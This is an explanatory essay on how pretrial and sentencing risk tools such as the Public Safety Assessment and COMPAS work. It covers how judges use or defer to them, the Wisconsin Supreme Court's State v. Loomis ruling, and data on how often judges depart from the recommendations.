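# Algorithmic risk scores in bail and sentencing when the judge formally decides

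## What is a risk score, and what is left for the judge to decide?

In criminal courts, a risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court, be arrested again or reoffend. American judges receive these scores at two points in a case. Soon after an arrest, a judge, or in some places a magistrate or court commissioner, decides whether to release the person or hold them in jail until trial. After a conviction, a judge chooses between prison and probation and sets the length of the sentence. At both points the law leaves the decision to the judge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a commercial risk score at sentencing on the condition that it not determine the sentence.

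The judge signs the order but may reach it in different ways. A judge may weigh the score against everything else in the file, or may approve whatever outcome the score points to. The second is ratification, meaning formal approval of a result that the tool has in fact determined. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what these tools produce and what they leave open.

### What the law lets the judge weigh

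Before trial the state has not proved its case, so a judge cannot lawfully jail someone as punishment. The decision depends mostly on the risk that the person will not return to court and, in many states, the risk that they will endanger someone in the meantime. The judge can order release on recognizance (release without paying money), add supervision, require cash bail or, where the law permits, order detention.

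Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe how bail decisions worked in Dane County, Wisconsin, during a field experiment that began in 2017. A court commissioner chose between a "signature bond" (the county's version of release on recognizance) and a cash bond. Under state law, the commissioner was to consider the number and gravity of the charges, the possible penalty, the defendant's record, any current probation or bail, and any earlier flight or forfeited bail. A cash bond, though, could be only as large as necessary to bring the defendant back to court. Protecting other people from serious bodily harm could justify other conditions of release, but not a larger sum. So even at a bail hearing, predictions of missed court and of new crime have different legal uses.

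Sentencing differs from bail because the judge has several aims at once. The federal sentencing statute, for example, lists just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public from further crimes by the defendant, and needed training or treatment. A risk score is mainly relevant to protection of the public. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on these tools, that judges may weigh deterrence and retribution whatever the prediction. A judge can accept that a man is unlikely to reoffend and still send him to prison for what he did. A harsh sentence for a low-risk defendant is therefore weak evidence that the judge disbelieved the score. A cash bond for a low-risk defendant is somewhat stronger evidence, since bail law gives the judge fewer other reasons to impose one.

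### The Public Safety Assessment, from record to score

Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now known as Arnold Ventures, funded its development, which finished in 2013. According to Greiner and colleagues, the developers wanted a tool that would work anywhere in the country without requiring an interview with the arrested person. Its inputs are therefore age, the current charge, and the criminal and court record. It does not use race or gender.

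Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that supports courts using the tool, publishes the full scoring rules in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). Nine factors, two of which also come in a combined form, add whole-number points toward three outcomes: failure to appear (FTA), new criminal arrest (NCA) and new violent criminal arrest (NVCA). The same factor can carry different weight for different outcomes. For example, a charge pending at the time of arrest adds one point toward failure to appear but three toward a new criminal arrest.

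A hypothetical defendant is 29 and has been arrested for a nonviolent felony theft. He has one other charge pending and a single misdemeanor conviction, for which he served a jail sentence. He missed a court date last year and another five years ago.

| Factor | His answer | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 29 | – | 0 | – |
| Current violent offense | No | – | – | 0 |
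| Current violent offense and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Failure to appear in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Failure to appear longer ago | Yes | 1 | – | – |
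| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Total points** | | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | | 5 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

The totals then convert to scales. Five or six points toward failure to appear make a score of 5, and so do seven or eight points toward a new arrest. The violence result is only a yes-or-no flag, which goes up at four points. Had the man been 22, his age would have added two points toward a new arrest and lifted that score to 6, the maximum. (The example is only an illustration: Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand in real cases, to avoid human error.)

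The table omits much of what lawyers argue about at a bail hearing, including work, housing, family and the strength of the evidence. It counts the current charge only if it is violent. The *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research acknowledges the awkward result that a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low.

### From score to recommendation

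The PSA scores a defendant's risk but does not recommend what a judge should do with, for example, a man who scores 5 and 5. The recommendation on release, bail and supervision comes from a second instrument, a local table called the decision-making framework. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) calls the framework a deterministic formula because the same scores and charges in one jurisdiction always yield the same recommendation. PSA scoring is identical everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework to fit its laws, resources and tolerance for risk.

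New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) has twelve steps. Several depend only on the charge. Murder and some gun offenses lead to "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores. A score of 6 on either scale has the same result, at least if the charge makes the defendant eligible for detention. None of these rules applies to the invented man, so his recommendation comes from a grid that combines his two scores. The recommendation is release at the strictest monitoring level, with a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week, plus electronic monitoring or home detention. At 22, with a new-arrest score of 6, he would have received "No Release Recommended".

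The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places a defendant with a 5 on both scores in the highest of five risk levels. It recommends a detention hearing, and maximum supervision if the judge releases him anyway. In Arizona, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015) added the two scores, a practice that the 2022 requirements now forbid. For his total of ten, the recommendation was "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended", which leaves open whether to release him.

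A defendant with the same record and the same pair of scores would go home with electronic monitoring or home detention under the first recommendation but face a detention hearing under the second. The prediction is the same in both places and only the policy differs, so a judge who treats the recommendation as a scientific finding about the defendant has misread it.

The wording of a recommendation can cause problems. New Jersey once used a two-part phrase much like Arizona's for its highest-risk defendants. *State of New Jersey vs. C.W.*, a 2017 appeal opinion, concerns a trial judge who denied the state's motion to detain such a defendant and ordered release. The opinion explains that the phrase was meant to present detention as the preferred option, with strict conditions as the fallback if the judge rejected detention. In March 2017 the courts' administrative director reworded the recommendation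 to advise plainly against release.

According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, the tool's owner, Arnold Ventures, replaced the decision-making framework in 2018 with a "release conditions matrix", for use only after a judge has already decided on release. *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to stop recommending detention or money bail and to drop automatic increases for serious charges. It also advises against coloring boxes red or orange, because the colors can alarm decision makers even though most high-scoring people succeed on release. New Jersey's framework of November 2024 still has detention recommendations, automatic increases and red boxes. Three of the four possible bail recommendations in Dane County's framework were amounts of cash.

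### COMPAS, by contrast

COMPAS, the tool at issue in *Loomis*, is a commercial product of Equivant, formerly Northpointe. It draws on an interview and questionnaire as well as records, so it covers matters the PSA leaves out, such as employment, drug use and the defendant's friends and family. It has separate scales for pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism, and others meant to identify treatment needs.

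COMPAS scores are deciles from 1 to 10 that rank a defendant against a comparison group. A score of 8 means that roughly 70 percent of that group scored lower, not that the defendant has an 80 percent chance of committing a new crime. The scores also don't come with a framework for converting them into a proposed sentence.

A defendant with the PSA table can redo the arithmetic and object to a mistake, but this is not possible with a COMPAS score because the company does not publish the weights. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct the COMPAS method suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum. If that is right, outsiders cannot check a score because the method is secret, not because it is complex.

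COMPAS seems typical in this respect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most tools now in use rely on older statistical techniques rather than machine learning. The PSA's weights appear to come from a standard regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The one deployed exception they could identify is a system at the Pennsylvania parole board that uses a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees.

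### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. For missed court dates, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen released person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen released person who did not, counting a tie as half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed eleven studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. They found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73, which they describe as typically good to excellent. Given one person who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 ranks the first as higher risk about seven times in ten. That is clearly better than chance, but it still puts many pairs in the wrong order. For tools used at sentencing, Dyevre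 and Shahvaroughi cite a range of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

An AUC measures only how well a score ranks people, so it cannot show whether a "high" score means a 20 percent chance of a new arrest or a 60 percent chance. That requires calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, which few validation studies report. Choosing the cutoff between low and high risk is a value judgment rather than a statistical one, because someone has to decide whether it is worse to jail more people who would have done nothing wrong or to release more people who will miss court or commit a crime. Validation studies also have a selective labels problem, since researchers can observe misconduct on release only for people who got out, and the test therefore excludes those whom judges kept in jail.

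National figures may not hold locally either. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, which summarizes the final results from Dane County, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that people with quite different failure-to-appear scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Their best guess, which they call uncertain, is that the PSA did not sort people by risk well there. If so, a commissioner in that county who set aside a high score may have lost little useful information.

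### Prediction, recommendation and decision

Even a perfect prediction would not tell a judge what to order, as Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Triage Score*. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, but the judge needs to know what difference intervening would make. Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four groups by how they would respond to cash bail: those who would avoid rearrest with or without it, those who would be rearrested either way, those whose rearrest it would prevent, and those whose rearrest it would cause. Two people with the same high score can belong to different groups, and the case for cash bail holds only for people whose rearrest it would prevent. Danser and colleagues estimate that in Dane County bail would deter only about five percent of arrested people.

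A recommendation moves from a risk score to an action by treating high risk as a reason to intervene. The judge still has to decide, and can consider facts the tool lacks and ask whether a condition would do any good. The judge may also be swayed by things that predict nothing, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own fatigue. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi include both possibilities in their account of human prediction, and which one dominates in any given court is an open question.

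Courts can combine these elements in four ways:

- **No score.** The judge works from the charges, the police affidavit, the record and whatever the lawyers say. Half of the cases in the Dane County trial ran like this, by random assignment.
- **Score only.** The judge sees a prediction and has to work out what follows from it, as with COMPAS at sentencing.
- **Score with recommendation.** The judge sees the prediction together with a proposed action. The PSA with a decision-making framework works this way. Kentucky's pretrial law and Virginia's sentencing worksheets are other versions.
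- **Binding rule.** The outcome follows automatically and no judge chooses it. Wisconsin's statewide bail schedule for misdemeanors comes close, although it uses the offense and not a risk score: people who could pay the listed amount left jail before they saw a commissioner.

A judge who receives a score with a recommendation may in practice rely mostly on the score. Greiner and colleagues spoke to a Dane County judge, Nicholas McNamara, who consulted the PSA printouts when he reviewed bail later in a case. He looked at the two six-point scores and the events behind them. He paid little attention to the violence flag, because he did not know how the tool calculated it, and he gave the recommendation little attention either.

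A risk score can also come to function as a binding rule, which is easy to imagine given judges' working conditions. First appearances in Dane County typically lasted three to seven minutes each, with 20 to 40 people on the day's list. In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, the judge made the first release decision without a hearing or arguments from either side, using an online file that held the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and, in some cases, the PSA. A judge in that position has full legal authority but little information on which to base a decision.

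### What discretion and ratification would look like

The Associated Press (2019) described a hearing in which a Dane County commissioner considered the case of a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanor cases, one of them over a violent attack on his fiancée. The commissioner called it a close call, then said he would order a signature bond "and go along with the Public Safety Assessment". He may have simply ratified the assessment. He may equally have weighed the arguments, found them balanced and sensibly let the assessment decide the matter as one more piece of evidence. We can't tell which from the hearing, because nobody knows what he would have ordered without the assessment.

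Over many cases, it is possible to distinguish judges who exercise real discretion from judges who merely follow the score. If judges exercise real discretion, they will treat people with identical scores differently because of legally relevant facts that the tool omits, such as a steady job or a threat to a witness. They will depart from recommendations for reasons particular to the defendant, and if the extra facts are useful, those departures should on the whole lead to better outcomes than following the recommendations would have. Removing the recommendation will change the decision in some close cases and leave most others the same.

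Under ratification, judges will follow the recommendation even when it carries no new information about the defendant. Suppose New Jersey officials changed one box of their grid so that scores of 5 and 5 led to "No Release Recommended". The invented man's record and scores would not change. If judges then began to detain people like him, the officials who changed the box would have decided those cases. Judges would probably also depart from the recommendation rarely and give reasons that do little more than cite the tool.

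A high agreement rate, the share of cases in which decision and recommendation match, is not enough to establish ratification, because two people reading the same criminal record will often reach the same answer. In the Dane County data reported by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the commissioner's decision matched the recommendation about 70 percent of the time even when the commissioner never saw it. The effect on the decision, meaning how much decisions change because the judge saw the score or recommendation, matters more. But that effect is also ambiguous by itself, since a judge who learns something useful from a score ought to change some decisions.

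How much is left for the judge to decide may also differ between parts of a single order. In Dane County, commissioners chose for themselves between a signature bond and cash. But in cases with a printout, when a commissioner ordered pretrial supervision without naming a level, staff automatically applied the level the framework recommended. Greiner and colleagues report that commissioners rarely if ever named one.

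## What did the Wisconsin Supreme Court decide in State v. Loomis?

On July 13, 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court denied Eric Loomis a new sentencing hearing in *State v. Loomis*. He had asked for one because the trial judge cited his COMPAS risk scores when refusing him probation. Writing for the majority in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) held that a judge may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing without violating due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, as long as the scores do not determine the outcome. No justice dissented. The rule works only if an appeal court can tell whether a score informed the judge's decision or determined it.

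### The plea and the sentence

In February 2013 someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed Loomis was the driver and charged him with recklessly endangering safety, fleeing a traffic officer, operating a car without its owner's consent and two firearm offenses. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. His lawyer's *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2015) points out that DNA tests on the gun excluded him.

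Loomis accepted a plea agreement on two of the less serious charges, fleeing the officer and operating the car without consent. Bradley describes both as guilty pleas, but the state's lawyers, Schimel and Remington (2016), say in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* that he pleaded no contest to the car charge. Prosecutors dismissed the other three charges but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them when choosing a sentence, up to the maximum for the crimes of conviction. For Loomis, that maximum was seventeen and a half years.

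A corrections agent then prepared a presentence report, the background document a judge reads before sentencing, and attached the COMPAS results. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. In the report, the Department of Corrections warned that it did not intend the scores to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to impose prison. It wanted judges to use them to identify people who would benefit from treatment and to choose conditions of supervision.

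At the hearing in August 2013, the prosecutor nevertheless listed the high scores among the factors for "determining the appropriate sentence". Judge Scott Horne discussed Loomis's chaotic childhood, patchy work history, long criminal record and need for treatment. He found that Loomis had been in the car during the shooting and called the crime extremely serious. He also told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The two consecutive sentences came to six years in prison, followed by five years of community supervision.

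### Horne's later explanation

Loomis asked Horne to resentence him, and Horne held two hearings on the request. In July 2014 he said that judges "consistently get training to make decisions about prison incarceration versus community supervision" with COMPAS. If that is accurate, Wisconsin judges were being trained to use COMPAS for a purpose that the printed warning ruled out.

At the second hearing, in January 2015, the defense called David Thompson, a forensic psychologist. Thompson testified that COMPAS was meant to help corrections departments allocate resources and match people to programs. He thought a judge could easily be swayed by the bar charts at the top of the report and overlook facts specific to the defendant. The state called no witnesses and argued that Horne had not relied on the scores.

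Horne denied the motion. He said "the sentence would have been exactly the same" if the presentence report had never mentioned COMPAS. He explained that the offense and Loomis's history had already suggested that Loomis was unlikely to succeed on supervision, and that the scores only reinforced this view.

### Three due process arguments

Loomis challenged only the risk scores, not the part of COMPAS that identifies treatment needs. His lawyer argued that Loomis could not test a score whose formula was a trade secret, and compared the case to *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), where a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defense was not allowed to see in full. Bradley found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve earlier arrests and at least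 five returns to custody while on parole. He could have corrected any wrong answer and argued that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

This deals with errors in the inputs, but Loomis's complaint was mostly about how the inputs were turned into a score. If the formula gave too much weight to old arrests, he had no way to find out, and the agent who filled in the assessment could not have told him. Rosenberg's *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2016) quotes a Department of Corrections manual that reminds staff that their training did not cover the weights. The two sides also disagreed about what went into the scores. Thompson testified that the recidivism and violence scales used only age at first offense, current age and criminal history. Schimel and Remington called this incorrect and cited the company's guide, which also lists factors such as drug involvement and criminal associates.

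The state reasonably argued that researchers can test a tool without its formula by following people over time and comparing their scores with what they go on to do. This works for measuring average accuracy, but it doesn't help a defendant who thinks the formula has misjudged him in particular. Four years after choosing COMPAS as its statewide tool, Wisconsin had not finished such a study on its own population. Bradley cited a New York study that found satisfactory accuracy and a 2010 California study in which the general recidivism scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. She added that the court was in no position to judge the science.

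Loomis next argued that a score built on group data cannot produce an individualized sentence, which Wisconsin law requires. Thompson compared COMPAS to car insurance, where a company charges teenage boys more without knowing which of them will crash. The Department of Corrections had itself given the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offense.

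Bradley accepted that a sentence determined by such a score would raise a due process problem. But a score considered together with other evidence would give the judge more information about the defendant and so help to individualize the sentence. She noted that the department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases, and wrote that the court expected judges to exercise discretion in the same way. On this reasoning, a group statistic is acceptable in an individual sentence because the judge is free to disagree with it.

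I think this is the right answer to the broad version of Loomis's complaint.

Any prediction about a person draws on experience of other people, including a judge's prediction that a man will fail on probation because he has failed before. But a defendant can see the judge's generalization and argue with it, which he can't do with COMPAS because its method of generalizing is secret.

Loomis's last argument concerned gender. In *State v. Harris* (2010), the same court had recognized a due process right not to be sentenced on the basis of gender. Nobody in the case could say exactly how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex. Bradley held that either use promoted accuracy, because men reoffend more often on average and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both sexes. She noted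 that Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, a separate constitutional challenge under which a court can reject even an accurate generalization about men and women. She also found no proof that Horne had relied on gender. Any defendant would find that hard to prove, because a judge can use a score that reflects gender without mentioning gender.

### What judges may and may not do with a score

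Under the ruling, a sentencing judge may treat a COMPAS score as one relevant factor for three purposes:

- diverting low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative
- assessing whether an offender can live safely and effectively under supervision in the community
- setting the conditions of probation or supervision, and the response to violations

A judge may not use the score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

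Every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must set out these limits in writing, along with five cautions:

- The company has invoked its proprietary rights to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
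- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin. Users must constantly monitor such tools and adjust them as populations change.
- The developers intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Bradley wanted officials to update the list as evidence came in, for example by removing or revising the Wisconsin caution after a local study.

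The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to keep apart. Loomis faced either probation or prison, so asking whether he could safely live in the community was close to asking whether to lock him up. Similarly, if a low score can help divert someone from prison, a high score at least takes that help away. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, praised the opinion as an unusually sophisticated treatment of these tools but said that, all else equal, a high score would make a person much less likely to avoid prison.

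### The dispute behind the caution on race

The caution about minority offenders rests partly on an analysis by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to commit new crimes, COMPAS labeled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. White defendants were more often wrongly labeled low risk. Northpointe, which then sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis, arguing that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups because similar shares of Black and white defendants labeled high risk were arrested again.

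Both claims can be true of the same scores. The table uses invented numbers, chosen so that one group's false alarm rate is double the other's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 500 | 400 |
| Labeled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Labeled high risk and arrested again | 300 | 180 |
| Labeled high risk but not arrested again | 200 | 120 |
| **Share of high-risk labels that proved right** | 60% | 60% |
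| **Share of people not arrested again who had a high-risk label** | 40% | 20% |
| **Share of people arrested again who had a low-risk label** | 40% | 55% |

Northpointe's kind of measure is the share of people labeled high risk who were arrested again. That share is 60 percent in both groups, so the label looks fair by this measure. ProPublica's is the share of people not arrested again who had been labeled high risk. That share is twice as high in Group A (200 of 500, or 40 percent) as in Group B (120 of 600, or 20 percent).

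The gap comes from the different rates of rearrest. Let *p* be the share of a group arrested again, *v* the share of high-risk labels that prove right, and *m* the share of rearrested people whom the tool missed. The false alarm rate is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If two groups have different rearrest rates (*p*), an imperfect tool with the same *v* and *m* for both groups must have different false alarm rates. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, because statistics can't determine it. Arrest records also reflect where police look for crime, so a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups may still reproduce bias in policing.

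The written caution contains none of this. A judge learns that some studies have "raised questions", but not how large the gap may be or what to do about it. Because race is an improper sentencing factor in Wisconsin, the judge could not discount only the scores of Black defendants, and the only lawful response seems to be to trust every defendant's score a little less.

### The two concurrences

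Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that Bradley's majority opinion sometimes used "consider" and "rely on" as if they meant the same thing. She took considering a score to mean observing it and weighing it with other factors, and relying on it to mean depending on it. She wrote that judges may consider COMPAS, but that relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

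Her distinction does not fit easily with the state's own position. Schimel and Remington conceded that Horne "did rely on COMPAS at sentencing" and defended this as proper. They probably meant only that he had taken the scores into account. But if the state's lawyers could use "rely" for conduct that the court approved, trial judges may have trouble with the word too.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would have required any judge who considers a risk tool to discuss on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular defendant. She also wrote that the justices' poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At oral argument they repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had refused, without comment, to let Northpointe file a brief on the subject, even though, Abrahamson wrote, it "needed all the help it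 could get."

The majority requires judges to explain their reasons other than the score, so a judge can comply while saying almost nothing about the score. Abrahamson would require judges to discuss the score itself, which would give an appeals court something to examine.

In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. This left the Wisconsin decision in force, but it was not a ruling on the merits and did not make the decision a rule for other states.

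### Is the judge really free to disagree?

Judges have broad legal freedom to disagree with a risk score. In *State v. Samsa*, an earlier Wisconsin case, the defendant's COMPAS risk score was low, but the trial judge decided he was a high risk, citing the treatment needs that COMPAS had identified. The court of appeals upheld the sentence. According to Wisconsin Law Journal's *Sentencing* (2014), it held that a judge may rely on some portions of the assessment while rejecting others.

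The decision also shows how little a judge needs to know about a tool to disagree with its developers. *Sentencing court didn’t err in its interpretation or application of COMPAS report* (2014), a critical commentary by the Wisconsin State Public Defender, suggests that the trial judge barely managed to present a disagreement with the developers rather than a misunderstanding of their product. The appeal court's deference protected his ruling in either case.

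Judges mostly lack the information they need to disagree with a score for good reason. Suppose a judge hears that a defendant has stopped using drugs. Whether the judge should therefore discount a high score depends on how much the score reflects the defendant's drug use, which the company won't disclose. The judge may count the same fact twice or not at all. The cautions don't solve this, because they are the same in every report. A judge who reads them may trust COMPAS less in general, but can't tell from them which scores are wrong.

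### How would an appeal court know?

The court never defined "determinative", which could mean at least two things. The state's lawyers took the court's rule to mean that a judge may not imprison someone *solely* because of the score. Almost any judge can satisfy that test by also mentioning the crime and the defendant's record.

On a stricter reading, the test is whether the sentence would have been different without the score. Horne's assurance that it would have been the same matters most on this reading, and Bradley gave that assurance considerable weight. But applied strictly, this test would never allow the score to decide a close case, and it is hard to see what considering a score would then amount to.

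Even when a judge must give independent reasons, a risk score can still determine the sentence, particularly when the law allows anything up to seventeen and a half years. Suppose a judge would give a certain defendant probation if his score were low and six years if it were high. If the score were high, the judge could truthfully cite a serious crime and a long record, and an appeal court would find these sufficient for a six-year sentence. But the crime and record would be the same if the score were low, so they would not explain why the judge chose six years instead of probation.

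The other reasons a judge gives for a sentence are also not entirely independent of the score. Bradley herself noted that COMPAS risk scores rest largely on criminal history, so people with high scores will usually have a record that a judge can cite as a separate reason for prison.

A judge can give a score too much weight without saying anything false, so appeal courts and trial judges are better at catching factual errors, which anyone can check against the record. Loomis's case included such an error. At the same hearing, Horne sentenced Loomis in an older case involving prescription pills, and treated it as an aggravating fact that someone had died. Both sides later agreed that the death had no connection to Loomis's actions, and Horne reduced that sentence.

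Wisconsin courts already had a way to determine whether a judge had relied on a piece of information. Rosenberg cited *State v. Travis* (2013), under which a court relies on inaccurate information if it gives that information "explicit attention" or "specific consideration". A judge's later denial does not settle the question, and it does not matter that other facts could have justified the sentence. Horne had named COMPAS aloud as a reason for refusing probation. Seventeen months later, when he was defending his decision, he said it had made no difference. Yet the supreme court concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight", less than the state had conceded.

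The best defense of the court's decision is that *Travis* deals with information a judge should not have used. The court had found that COMPAS was a legitimate factor, so it had no reason to treat every mention of it as an error. It only had to ask whether the score had determined the sentence, and the evidence in this case suggests that it had not. Horne believed that Loomis was a repeat offender who had taken part in a drive-by shooting and refused to accept responsibility. Many judges would have chosen prison on those facts. Loomis's lawyer also acknowledged at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

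A broader defense is that judges have to predict dangerousness with or without a score, and nobody can inspect how a judge weighs the evidence. If COMPAS had been banned, Horne would have made the same prediction by intuition, from much the same record. A ban would also have deprived low-risk defendants of evidence that might keep them out of prison. Appeal courts also can't see how much psychiatric testimony or a victim's statement really influenced a sentence.

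That defense is a better argument for admitting the score than for trusting the "not determinative" test. Loomis was an easy case because so much else pointed to prison. The test matters most for a defendant on the border between probation and prison, where the score is most likely to change the decision, but those are also the cases where a transcript is least likely to show its effect. Judges could make that effect easier to detect by writing down a provisional sentence, with reasons, before opening the COMPAS results. An appeals court could then see whether the sentence changed and how the judge explained it. The *Loomis* majority did not require this, and a judge who reads the whole presentence report in one sitting may not know what the sentence would have been without the score.

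## How often do judges depart from the recommendation, and what reasons do they give?

An agreement rate combines how often judges follow recommendations to release people with how often they follow recommendations to hold or restrict them, so courts with similar rates can depart from the recommendations in different directions. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) found that judges in a large county in the southeastern United States matched the recommendation 53 percent of the time, and that when they departed from it, they mostly did so to release people. *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* (Copp, Casey and colleagues, 2022) found that judges in another large southeastern county matched the recommendation in less than half of cases, and often departed from it to impose harsher terms.

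### Two counties, two directions

Bechtel and colleagues studied 8,486 people in a county that had recently adopted the PSA, using data from 2017 and 2018. Pretrial services officers scored each person, consulted the local release conditions matrix, and recommended either release or detention. Judges followed 81 percent of the 1,867 release recommendations but only 45 percent of the 6,619 detention recommendations. More than nine in ten departures therefore favored the defendant.

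It would be a mistake to conclude that these judges rejected the PSA. The matrix has no detention option, so every recommendation to detain was the officers' own addition. Officers wanted to detain even 53 percent of people with the lowest score for a new arrest, while judges detained 14 percent of that group. Among people with a score of 5, officers recommended detention for 95 percent and judges ordered it for 65 percent. The judges jailed far fewer people than the officers wanted, but their decisions rose with the scores at least as steeply as the officers' recommendations did. (The data show only whether a judge released someone, not on what conditions, so agreement on release may hide disagreement about supervision.)

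The second county used the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, which other states have also adopted. Copp and colleagues found that judges there frequently replaced the recommendation with something more punitive, often a financial condition. They did this especially to Black and Latino defendants. After the county adopted the tool, people did not spend much less time in jail, and judges did not release people without financial conditions much more often.

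### New York City, 2021 to 2023

New York City has much fuller figures. Before arraignment, the defendant's first court appearance, staff of the city's Criminal Justice Agency interview defendants in the courthouse cells and score them from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to attend every court date. Higher scores favor release, whereas higher PSA scores indicate greater risk. The tool then recommends for or against release on recognizance, or suggests that the judge consider all options. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, compared these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments.

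The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88 percent of people. Judges followed that recommendation in 83 percent of misdemeanor cases, 51 percent of nonviolent felony cases and 30 percent of violent felony cases. When the tool recommended against release on recognizance, judges followed it in 75 percent of misdemeanor cases, 89 percent of nonviolent felony cases and 96 percent of violent felony cases. In violent felony cases, judges were therefore much more likely to follow the tool when it recommended the stricter option.

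Part of this gap comes from how Goh and colleagues count agreement. A judge follows a recommendation for release on recognizance only by ordering exactly that, but any other decision, whether supervised release, bail or remand (jail without bail), counts as following a recommendation against it. In violent felony cases with a recommendation for release on recognizance, judges ordered supervised release 29 percent of the time and bail or remand 41 percent. Counting supervised release as following the recommendation would almost double the agreement rate, to 59 percent.

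Even so, 41 percent is a high rate of bail and remand for people whom the tool rates as very likely to return to court. Judges reacted most strongly to firearm and weapons charges. Among violent felony defendants recommended for release on recognizance, they ordered it for only 11 percent of those facing such charges, compared with 48 percent of those facing assault charges. Even among violent felony defendants with a perfect score of 25, judges released only 39 percent on recognizance, although an earlier validation study found that 96 percent of people with that score attend every court date.

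These departures look hard to justify under New York law, because judges may set bail only to secure a defendant's return to court, not to protect the public. In the validation study, 92 percent of violent felony defendants whom the tool recommended for release on recognizance, and who were released, attended every court date. But that figure has a selective labels problem, because judges may have detained the defendants they thought most likely to flee.

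The statute also lists factors that judges must consider, some of which may have no link to court attendance. Amendments in 2022 extended three of them to all cases: past violations of protective orders, a history of using or possessing firearms, and whether the current allegations involve serious harm. A judge who departs from the recommendation in a gun case may be following that list. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this tension, but they still see low agreement as a problem and want the city to train judges in the science behind the tool.

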